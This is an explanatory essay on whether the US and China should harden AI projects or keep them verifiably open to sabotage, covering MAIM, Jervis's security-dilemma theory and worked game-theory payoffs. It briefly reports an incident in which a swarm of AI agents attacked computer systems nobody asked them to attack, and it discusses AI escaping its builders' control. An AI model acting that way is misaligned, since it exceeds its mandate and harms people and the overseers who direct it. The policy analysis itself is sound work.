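# Defence or Cooperation in a Great-Power AI Race

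## The choice facing rival states

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but companies in the United States and China are trying to, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. A government that fears its rival's progress can defend itself, by guarding its AI projects and protecting its cities and networks, or it can cooperate with its rival. Cooperation between armed rivals often requires each side to deliberately leave something valuable open to attack and let the other check that it has done so, an arrangement called verifiable vulnerability.

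Cooperation of that kind can look very odd to the government that has to agree to it. A government might be training its most advanced AI at one huge data centre with many thousands of specialised chips. A rival could disrupt the work by hacking the cooling system, bribing an engineer to corrupt the training data or, at the extreme, firing a missile. The government could make such attacks harder by digging the site into a mountain, vetting staff more strictly or spreading the work over several hidden locations. The rival asks the government not to take these measures, which are known as hardening.

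*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls on the great powers to reach "formal understandings not to pursue" fortified data centres, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Fortification protects a data centre whether it will design medicines or weapons, and a rival cannot tell which from the outside. A rival that expects to lose its power to intervene has a motive to strike before construction is finished. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe.

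Agreeing to limit security would still carry risks for the government. The rival might secretly tighten its own, and a site that foreign spies can enter may also admit thieves and terrorists. Security would therefore have to fall within a narrow range, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes as strong enough to keep the technology away from non-state groups but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another.

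### Why states fear a rival's lead

A rival's AI project could threaten a state by giving the rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state, even a nuclear-armed one, could effectively resist it. AI might produce such a lead because AI can do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully automated AI research an intelligence recursion. They roughly estimate that 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace would supply the labour of a million researchers. Their argument assumes only a tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of development into a year. A rival who started six months behind would soon be five years behind, measured at the old pace. Delaney stresses in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the danger depends on the gap between rivals rather than on any particular level of capability, so China would probably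 keep its standing if its systems stayed close behind the American ones.

The project could also fail through loss of control, meaning that an advanced AI system escapes the direction of its builders and harms them and their rivals alike. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the likely result of running a recursion at full speed with the safeguards that existed in 2025. The worry has since become more concrete. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors. Amodei also describes an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was slight, but a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic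 harm.

A state that fears only a rival's success has a reason to develop AI faster, while one that fears an accident has a reason to want all states, including itself, to slow down.

In early December 2026 the United States is ahead, though by how much depends on the measure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published this month, puts China six to seven months behind, or thirteen to fourteen if its companies could not closely follow American ones. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a much smaller gap in October, but its figure comes from scores on a single benchmark and predates the newest American models. The United States and China have also reached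 two agreements on AI, neither of which limits what either country may build. After a summit in Washington in September they agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

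### What a state can defend

In this debate, "defence" can mean defending a state's AI projects, its population and infrastructure, or its nuclear forces. The claim that defence is feasible means something different in each case.

Defending an AI project means ensuring that a rival cannot stop the work before it finishes, at least not without consequences the rival would be unwilling to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any state can currently do this. Data centres above ground have no protection against hypersonic missiles. Building below ground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Delaney is less sceptical, suggesting that a determined government might continue the work underground or train its systems across many sites at once.

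Defending a population is feasible if an attack would do limited damage, which depends on the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage with engineered pathogens, because a cure takes longer to produce than a new disease. They think attackers also have the advantage against power grids and water systems, where known software faults can go unrepaired for years or decades. Frequently updated software, such as a web browser, is easier to defend.

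A state's nuclear forces need only survive a surprise attack in large enough numbers to retaliate. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole arsenal before the owner reacted, and thinks dozens of warheads might remain. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that enough would survive. They imagine sensors that expose submarines by making the ocean "transparent", and AI that locates every mobile launcher.

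Protecting cities from a nuclear attack requires a far more effective defence than protecting a nuclear force. Suppose a state has 600 warheads and an enemy's surprise attack destroys 95% of them. The thirty that survive are enough to ruin thirty cities, so the state has successfully defended its nuclear force. If the state instead launches all 600 and the enemy's missile shield stops 95% of them, thirty still get through, so the shield has failed to protect the enemy's cities.

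Much disagreement comes from confusing different kinds of defence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s that never produced a reliable shield against Soviet missiles, to illustrate how hard it is to overcome an attacker's advantage. That example is evidence about defending cities from nuclear attack, but it has little bearing on whether a tunnel can protect a data centre from saboteurs or whether a hospital can withstand hackers. Beliefs about one kind of defence also shape policy on another. A government that trusts its nuclear forces to survive a rival's superintelligence has less reason to sabotage the rival's data centres, even if sabotage would be easy.

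### Two games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its simplest games often appear in arguments about rival states. In both versions below, states A and B each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to leave their AI projects open to sabotage or harden them. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's ranking first.

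The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stays open | B hardens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays open | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hardens | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays open, A gets 4 by hardening and 3 by staying open. If B hardens, A gets 2 by hardening and 1 by staying open. Hardening is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it gives A a better result whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both harden and get 2, although both would get 3 if they stayed open. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, because neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

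The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined hunters able to catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while each is tempted to chase a passing hare.

| Stag hunt | B stays open | B hardens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays open | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A hardens | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each state now prefers mutual openness to being the only one to harden. Hardening is no longer dominant, because each state's best move is to copy the other. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both states stay open and one in which both harden. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If the numbers represent amounts and not just ranks, A can expect to do better by staying open whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to stay open.

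In a stag hunt, inspections that prove the rival's projects are still open are enough to make openness the best choice. The same proof is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because A gains by hardening against an open rival. A would stay open only if hardening brought a penalty or if B had a long future in which to retaliate. B may not have that chance in a race that one side can win for good.

Which table fits the United States and China depends on what their leaders want and fear. Leaders have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma if they expect a hardened project to deliver a decisive advantage safely, and those of the stag hunt if they expect a lone sprint to end in war or loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast,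 before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Caution on one side is not enough, because if B is going to harden regardless, A's best reply in either table is to harden too. The tables also treat each state as a single decision-maker. This assumption fits the United States poorly because, as Delaney concedes, private companies there make many of the important decisions.

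### Deterrence

A state can try to change its rival's payoffs. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a good safe discourages burglars. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains, even if the act succeeds. Either can lower the payoff of 4 that tempts a state to harden alone in the prisoner's dilemma. If that payoff drops below 3, mutual openness becomes an equilibrium and the game turns into a stag hunt. But the rival has to believe the threat, and carrying out a punishment may hurt the punisher as well.

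Mutual assured destruction (MAD), the starkest form of deterrence by punishment, is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. An attack on the enemy's missile silos might destroy most of the missiles, but the rest would be enough to wreck the attacker's cities. MAD therefore requires nuclear forces to be safe and cities to be exposed, which sounds perverse. Missiles on hidden submarines make the balance more stable because striking first gains nothing. Missile defences around cities make it less stable, even if they are imperfect, because a state that struck first would need to stop only the few missiles its attack had missed.

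AI projects fit this model only in part. The prospect of a cyberattack that would ruin a training run, and with it a bid for dominance, deters by denial. A threat against a rival's other assets deters by punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues include both among the responses open to states. The difference matters in practice because denial requires a state to find and reach the rival's project, perhaps many times, while punishment allows it to choose any target the rival values.

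### Four positions

Hendrycks and colleagues propose applying the logic of MAD to AI by keeping each side's projects open to sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for "defensive acceleration", or heavy investment in technologies that protect societies from attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to race for a decisive lead. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports President Trump's statement of the premise behind such a race, "whoever wins AI wins". Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, want states to agree not to build superintelligence until they have good reason to think it safe, and to set up ways to enforce a halt well before they need one.

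Many people combine parts of these views. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei still wants development to slow, and wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to chips. The last two aims may be hard to combine. Two Chinese ministries had already objected to the chip rules of 16 November when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

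## How the feasibility of defence changes the game

Hardening an AI project helps a state only if it keeps saboteurs out, in which case the state might be able to finish a superintelligence undisturbed. A tunnel that saboteurs can still enter costs money and alarms the rival without protecting the project. Political scientists have argued for decades about how the strength of defence affects cooperation between rivals, and much of that debate goes back to a single article.

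In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks "why are we not all dead?", given that no world authority enforces agreements and states often frighten one another without meaning to. Part of the answer is how much a state loses if it cooperates and its rival cheats. A hunter who will starve without food today may abandon a group stag hunt to chase a hare, even if he trusts his companions and prefers venison. Most states are less vulnerable than that. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain well enough that it could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs.

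The same question divided Americans over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely live with a Soviet lead. Supporters said that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

A state that is hard to ruin can therefore cooperate more easily, because it can wait to see what its rivals do. But Jervis notes that if a state would also lose little from a complete breakdown of cooperation, its rivals cannot influence it by threatening one. Cooperation does best when each state could survive being cheated but would lose heavily in the long run if the arrangement collapsed.

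### Jervis's two variables

Jervis finds that two conditions determine when one state's safety comes at another's expense, namely whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell them apart.

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The balance between offence and defence affects how much each side must spend in an arms race. Suppose that one dollar of defence cancels three dollars of attacking forces. If a rival spends $9 billion on tanks, the state can answer with $3 billion of anti-tank weapons, and the rival can make up whatever security it has lost for $1 billion, so the race soon dies out. If the ratio is reversed, each response has to be larger than the last. In a crisis, a state with strong defences does better to stay behind them than to attack, but when the side that strikes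 first gains a great deal, two governments that both want peace may still go to war because each fears that the other will move first.

The other variable is whether the weapons that protect a state would also help it attack. Tanks can lead an invasion or cut one off, while fortifications cannot be used to invade. When defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. They can also agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack.

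Such bans have been rare. Jervis gives the naval agreements of the 1920s as an example, and they come close to verifiable vulnerability. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Without fortified bases, the American fleet would find it harder to attack Japan, while Japan's smaller fleet could not expect to win far from home. The bargain worked while both countries wanted to keep what they had, but broke down when Japan later decided to expand.

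### Four worlds

Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | A milder security dilemma: states of similar strength can all be fairly safe |
| Offence and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states need no offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves |

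Cooperation is easiest in the doubly stable world because strong defence lets a state survive a mistake about its rival, and visible differences between weapons make that mistake less likely. If only defence is strong, states are fairly safe but can still misread one another's armies. States that can tell weapons apart but lack strong defence can see a threat coming but may be unable to stop it.

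Jervis thinks most of history fits the milder dilemma, since defending is usually easier than attacking but the armies that hold fortifications can also attack. European leaders before 1914 acted as if they were in the doubly dangerous world, because Bismarck's quick victories had led them to expect that the next war would reward whoever moved first. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong within months. Had they understood the weapons they already had, Germany could have made itself secure behind strong defences, France could have made its frontier almost impregnable, and nobody would have needed to race to mobilise. Beliefs about defence can therefore do as much damage as the facts, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival's data centres will soon be impossible to attack has the same reason to hurry as one that is right.

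Nuclear weapons complicate the scheme, because nobody in 1978 could defend a city against them. Jervis nevertheless counts mutual deterrence as the equivalent of strong defence, because both sides can be secure at the same time and at modest cost. Hardening a missile silo then counts as purely defensive, while protecting a city counts as mostly offensive, which reverses the usual labels. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles.

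Hardening an AI project may be less harmless than hardening a missile silo, even though a data centre inside a mountain is just as immobile. The silo protects a state's means of answering an attack, while the data centre may protect its means of winning outright. Jervis describes a similar problem with passive defences in the 1930s. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because they would realise that France could no longer enter Germany. The forts themselves threatened nobody, but they protected a state that went on to threaten its other neighbours.

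Jervis's optimism about strong defence applies well to hospitals, power grids and nuclear forces that can survive an attack, but poorly to AI projects. An AI project that no rival can stop helps whoever wants to overturn the balance of power, and outsiders cannot see its purpose.

### Motives

Jervis mostly discusses states that want to keep what they have. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, separates these "security seekers" from "greedy" states, which would want to expand even if they were safe. A security seeker that faces a greedy rival may come to want expansion too, to protect itself, and its stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. By the same logic, a government with no wish to dominate anyone might still race for superintelligence if it believed that its rival wanted to dominate. Some of Glaser's colleagues objected that a player's payoffs should not change with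 the type of opponent, and Glaser concedes that a better treatment needs a game played over several periods.

Jervis observed that governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot infer a rival's motives from its weapons. Glaser calls this assumption a logical error, because a government that has learned nothing new about a rival's motives has no reason to change its view of them. If a peaceful state and an aggressive one would both dig the same tunnel, digging it should not make a state seem more aggressive. The tunnel still matters because of what it would let an aggressive state do.

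Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state is harder to deal with because measures meant to deter it may frighten it further. In an article for the university magazine GW Research (2011), Glaser argues that a state can show that it is not greedy by returning a rival's cooperation when it would otherwise have armed. The article gives three examples of arms races that left the states that chose them less secure: Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

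In the same article, Glaser was hopeful about China because the width of the Pacific and the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons would allow both the United States and China to protect their vital interests, although Taiwan might still draw them into conflict. If AI gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, it would overcome those protections. If nuclear forces can survive a rival's superintelligence, Glaser's case for restraint still largely holds.

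### Can anyone measure the balance?

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether offence or defence has the advantage. Critics say that scholars have never agreed on how to define the balance and could not measure it even if they did. In reply, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Such an estimate is possible in principle, but governments have often got it wrong. Jervis recounts that early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war credited cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles with restoring the advantage of defence. Later work cast doubt on this, and Jervis did not say which view was right.

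The historical record does not clearly support the theory either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) tested Jervis's claims against three and a half centuries of wars. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an earlier version of the paper found that the frequency of war in broad historical periods contradicted the standard predictions. This is a serious problem for forecasting peace from technology alone, but less so for the narrower claim that the balance changes what a careful government should do, since governments have often misjudged the balance.

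*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. In this model, improving defence from a low level can leave both states worse off until it has improved a great deal. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that still break out are long and destructive. When offence has a large advantage, the outcome is between these two, because war is likely but tends to be short.

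For AI projects, a simpler measure is the chance that a hardened project would survive a rival's attempt to sabotage it. Its meaning is clear because a project is either finished or stopped. Estimating this chance is still largely guesswork, as no government has a long record of past attacks to draw on. But analysts can work out how incentives change as the chance rises.

### A game with sabotage

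The following game is an original illustration with invented payoffs. Two equal rivals each choose between two policies. A state that stays exposed lets its rival inspect its AI projects and makes no dash, meaning an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first. A state that hardens protects its projects, shuts out the inspectors and dashes. Each state tries to sabotage any dash by the other. Six quantities decide the outcome:

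- d is the chance that a hardened project survives sabotage.
- q is the chance that a completed dash ends in loss of control.
- W is what the winner gains and the loser loses, here 10.
- D is what loss of control costs each side, here 50.
- K is the cost of a dash that sabotage stops, here 5.
- c is the cost of hardening, here 1.

If both states harden and both projects survive, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first to finish matters.

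| What the two states do | Payoff to the state in question |
|---|---|
| Both stay exposed | 0 |
| It hardens, its rival stays exposed | d[(1 − q)W − qD] − (1 − d)K − c |
| It stays exposed, its rival hardens | −d[(1 − q)W + qD] |
| Both harden | −d(2 − d)qD − (1 − d)K − c |

With d = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a state that hardens alone has a 90% chance of finishing. Finishing brings a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50, so it is worth 4 on average. Multiplying by the 90% chance of finishing gives 3.6. Subtracting 0.5 for the 10% chance of a failed dash and 1 for hardening leaves 2.1. The exposed rival loses 12.6 on average, because it suffers whether the dash succeeds or goes wrong.

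If both harden, the chance that at least one project survives, d(2 − d), is 99%. Each state then faces nearly the full 10% risk of losing 50. The prize cancels out, since each is as likely to lose 10 as to win it. Each state's expected payoff is −6.45.

The results for three values of d, with q still at 0.1, show how the incentives shift.

| | d = 0.4 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
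| Harden alone | −2.4 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| Stay exposed alone | −5.6 | −8.4 | −12.6 |
| Both harden | −7.2 | −7.2 | −6.45 |

At d = 0.4, staying exposed is better whatever the rival does. Hardening alone loses 2.4, and hardening in reply to a hardened rival loses 7.2, compared with 5.6 for staying exposed. Staying exposed remains dominant until d reaches about 0.52.

When d is between about 0.52 and 0.67, the game is a stag hunt. The trust required for mutual exposure rises quickly within this range. At d = 0.55, staying exposed has the higher expected payoff if a state thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to do the same. The threshold is 67% at d = 0.6 and 93% at d = 0.65. A modest improvement in tunnelling could therefore make two governments' existing level of trust inadequate, even after they had kept to an agreement for years.

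Above 0.67 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both harden and both lose more than 6.

Better defence makes cooperation harder here because it protects a project that could defeat the rival. A quick reading of Jervis would suggest the opposite. The effect is also abrupt. Raising the feasibility of defence from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the best choice unchanged, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

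### The risk of losing control

The boundaries depend heavily on q, the chance that a completed dash escapes its builders.

| Chance of losing control | Exposure is dominant | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d below 0.40 | never | d above 0.40 |
| 0.05 | d below 0.46 | d from 0.46 to 0.50 | d above 0.50 |
| 0.10 | d below 0.52 | d from 0.52 to 0.67 | d above 0.67 |
| 0.15 | d below 0.58 | d above 0.58 | never |
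| 0.20 | d below 0.64 | d above 0.64 | never |

With no risk of losing control, the stag hunt disappears and the rivals go straight from having no reason to harden to having an overwhelming one. When that risk is 15% or more, mutual exposure is an equilibrium however well hardening works, because even an unstoppable dash is a bad gamble. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* present models with similar payoffs for racing and pausing, and both also find that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable.

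The 15% threshold comes from invented payoffs, and leaders with different values would put it elsewhere even if they agreed completely about the engineering. It equals (W − c)/(W + D), so it rises as loss of control seems less bad relative to defeat. Officials who thought the two equally bad, roughly the "Better dead than Red" attitude, would set D at 10 instead of 50. For them, a dash that was certain to survive sabotage would stay attractive until the risk reached 45%.

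Perceived risk matters more than actual risk here too. If a company persuades its government that it has cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 5%, and hardening works well, the government's incentives change from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma. The company may have made a dash safer but also more likely. Whether the world is safer overall depends on whether the improvement is real.

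### What inspection adds

Jervis thought inspection was useful when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, because it relieves immediate fears and gives warning of trouble. This reassurance and warning are enough for cooperation in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspection can still change the game if it catches cheating in time to stop it. Suppose an exposed state has a chance v of detecting its rival's secret hardening while sabotage would still work. The lone hardener's chance of finishing then falls from d to d(1 − v). At d = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a v of about 0.26 removes the gain from hardening alone, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Even if hardening were perfect, a one-in-three chance of timely detection would be enough. The required chance is fairly low because a failed dash leaves a state much worse off and even a successful one is risky.

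Inspectors would have to do better to remove the stag hunt's bad equilibrium, in which both sides harden. If two hardened rivals have shut out each other's inspectors, v must be about 0.49, at the same values, before exposure is the better choice whatever the rival does. Only detection in time to act, followed by action, counts towards v, so finding the tunnel after it is finished does not.

### Making defeat less costly

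Better protection of AI projects makes mutual exposure harder to sustain in this game, but other kinds of defence can make it easier. Nuclear forces that would survive the winner's superintelligence reduce W, the amount a winner could take from a loser, as do power grids and hospitals that can withstand attack. If these protections cut W from 10 to 5 while q stays at 0.1, a side that hardens alone loses at every value of d. Its best possible result, with a project certain to survive, is −1.5, compared with 3 at the original payoffs.

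Jervis's argument about vulnerability applies again here. A state that could survive its rival's victory has less reason to prevent that victory or to seek its own. A government might sensibly leave its data centres open to sabotage while spending heavily to protect its submarines, and protecting the submarines would make it easier to keep the data centres exposed.

Protecting populations is trickier, because some protections harm the rival. A shield is worth b to the state that builds it, costs c, and harms the rival by h. A vaccine factory has an h of about zero, so if b is greater than c, both states should build one, and neither needs an agreement or an inspector. Jervis similarly notes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars.

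A shield that stops a rival's retaliation is another matter. Let b = 3, c = 1 and h = 4.

| | B builds no shield | B builds a shield |
|---|---|---|
| A builds no shield | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A builds a shield | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

Each state gains 2 by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both finish at −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one as long as h, the harm to the other state, exceeds the builder's net gain of 2. If h were 1, both states would end up at 1 and would be right to build despite the harm. A state that objects to a rival's shield therefore needs to estimate how much harm the shield does, because both states could be better off with shields even if each shield makes the other state less safe.

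Glaser's essay in Foreign Affairs cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, as a case in which cooperation served both sides better than competition. In the shield game, a state's gain from building does not depend on what its rival builds, so the game never becomes a stag hunt, as the sabotage game can. Reassurance alone would not have stopped either superpower from building a missile shield. Each also had to expect that the other would build in response.

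### What the game leaves out

In the sabotage game, hardening and dashing are a single act. A real government could protect a data centre against criminals without planning to dash. If its rival could verify this, the protection would be harmless, and both governments could allow it. The game describes the case in which the rival cannot verify it.

Real rivals are also unequal. Suppose that state A's hardened projects would survive sabotage 80% of the time and state B's only 50%, with q at 0.1. A would gain 1.2 by hardening alone, while B would lose 1.5, so B would keep an agreement to stay exposed but A would not. Once A hardens, B does slightly better by hardening as well, losing 10.7 instead of 11.2. A single well-defended state is therefore enough to undo the agreement, and even A ends up worse off than under it, at −3.8.

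With a third or fourth power in the race, more states would have to stay exposed. If three other states are each 90% likely to do so, and decide independently, the chance that all of them do is only 73%. But each extra rival could also sabotage a state that hardened alone. A project with an 80% chance of surviving one campaign of sabotage has a 64% chance of surviving two independent ones, which would put that state back below the 0.67 threshold if the prize stayed the same.

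The rivals in the game also choose only once. States that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later, and Jervis recommends breaking one large bargain into many small ones so that no single betrayal does much harm. This should help in the years before a dash, when governments can trade inspections one site at a time. It helps less with the dash itself, because at d = 0.9 nine dashes in ten end in victory or loss of control, and only one in ten leaves the other state able to retaliate later.

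Sabotage might also start a war, a risk the game includes only as far as K and c cover it. If mutual hardening became so dangerous that each state would rather be the only one exposed, the prisoner's dilemma would become the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other until one swerves. At d = 0.9, this would take an extra expected loss of more than 6.15 for each side. In Chicken, a state stays exposed if it is convinced that its rival will harden, so each has a motive to look reckless. Jervis notes that players may even pretend not to understand the danger.

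Finally, the game assumes that a state always tries to sabotage a rival's dash. The state might be bluffing, because attacking a nuclear-armed power is frightening. To the hardener, a threat that may be empty has the same effect as better hardening. Suppose a project would survive an attack half the time and the risk of losing control is 10%. If the attack is certain, d is 0.5 and exposure is dominant. If the hardener thinks the attack is only 50% likely, d rises to 0.75 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the project is no better protected.

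## Keeping AI projects open to sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to keep states able and willing to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, even as AI projects become easier to protect. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, of the data company Scale AI. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) responded to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

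MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. The forecast is that a great power will sabotage a rival's project once the project seems likely to produce a decisive strategic advantage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect this to "become the default regime". The advice is that states should keep their projects open to sabotage, so that the threat stays believable and rarely has to be carried out. A reader could accept either one without the other.

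### From fear to agreement

The argument starts with what a state could lose by coming second. States put up with rivals that have more ships or better aircraft because the disadvantage is serious but bearable. Hendrycks and Khoja think a monopoly on superintelligence would be different, because its owner could keep inventing and deploying new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They also think the owner could not reassure other states. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Delaney looked for a promise that might work and found one candidate, in which the rules for American AI models would forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits.

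Even the leader's allies would have grounds for alarm, because human oversight would be weakest during an intelligence recursion.

Fear leads to deterrence only if states can act on it, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they can. Work on the most capable systems needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. In 2025 most AI companies' security was too weak to keep a well-funded state from getting their information. A powerful state could also block the fragile supply chains for the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money from its research and let less careful competitors pull ahead, so for now the race helps to keep projects exposed.

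A government that expects sabotage may decide that a dash is not worth starting. If it goes ahead, it has to pay for guards, tunnels and spare sites, which leaves less for research. If its rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, it also has a reason to choose safer and slower ones. Mutual deterrence slows both sides, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI*, whereas in an ordinary race each side tries to slow the other.

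Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to hold for some years, until states can replace it with something they can verify. A wary government will not accept a halt that its rival could secretly break, so any agreement needs a way to detect violations and stop them. States that can already spy on and sabotage each other's projects have a crude way to do both. Inspections, and chips that reveal their location, could gradually replace the spying. The threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to build an inspection system, which they are otherwise unlikely to do quickly.

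### Making sabotage less dangerous

Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and most of the detailed advice in MAIM is about lowering that risk.

An escalation ladder is a sequence of responses that both sides understand in advance. It runs from covert interference through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to hostilities that go beyond AI. Starting near the bottom gives the target a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the attacker also learns whether mild measures are enough.

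Remote siting means building data centres far from cities and from other critical infrastructure. A strike would kill fewer people, and the country attacked would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a wider war. Some governments have instead put sensitive military sites among civilians to discourage attack.

Transparency protects the owner of a harmless project. If inspectors can confirm that a site is not running an intelligence recursion, a rival is less likely to attack it because of a rumour. Regular talks between governments would also reduce this risk by clarifying what each would treat as a threat.

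The remaining measure, leaving projects open to sabotage, asks the most of governments. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes deliberately not pursuing the level of cybersecurity meant to keep out the most capable states. Weaker security lets rivals see what a project is doing and disrupt it by cyberattack instead of by missile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects came to resist cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Good cybersecurity on its own could therefore make war more likely, because it removes the less violent ways to stop a project.

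### Choosing to stay vulnerable

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is an early and detailed critique of MAIM. Khoja's reply, in a comment below the essay, contains the clearest statement of what states would have to do over time under MAIM. Khoja argues that AI development currently has some "fortunate" features, chiefly that it takes place in a few enormous sites that a great power can watch and cripple. Those features may not last, because training might come to need less centralised computing power, governments might take over the projects and guard them closely, or companies might build underground. In that case, Khoja argues, states should deliberately preserve their mutual vulnerability. They could agree to keep their computing power concentrated even when they no longer need to, disclose its amount, location and use, and leave it unfortified.

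A state might accept this because it gains the same access to its rival's projects, and because the alternative is a race that could end in loss of control. A tunnel also protects nothing until it is finished, so a state that started to dig would reveal its plans years before they could succeed.

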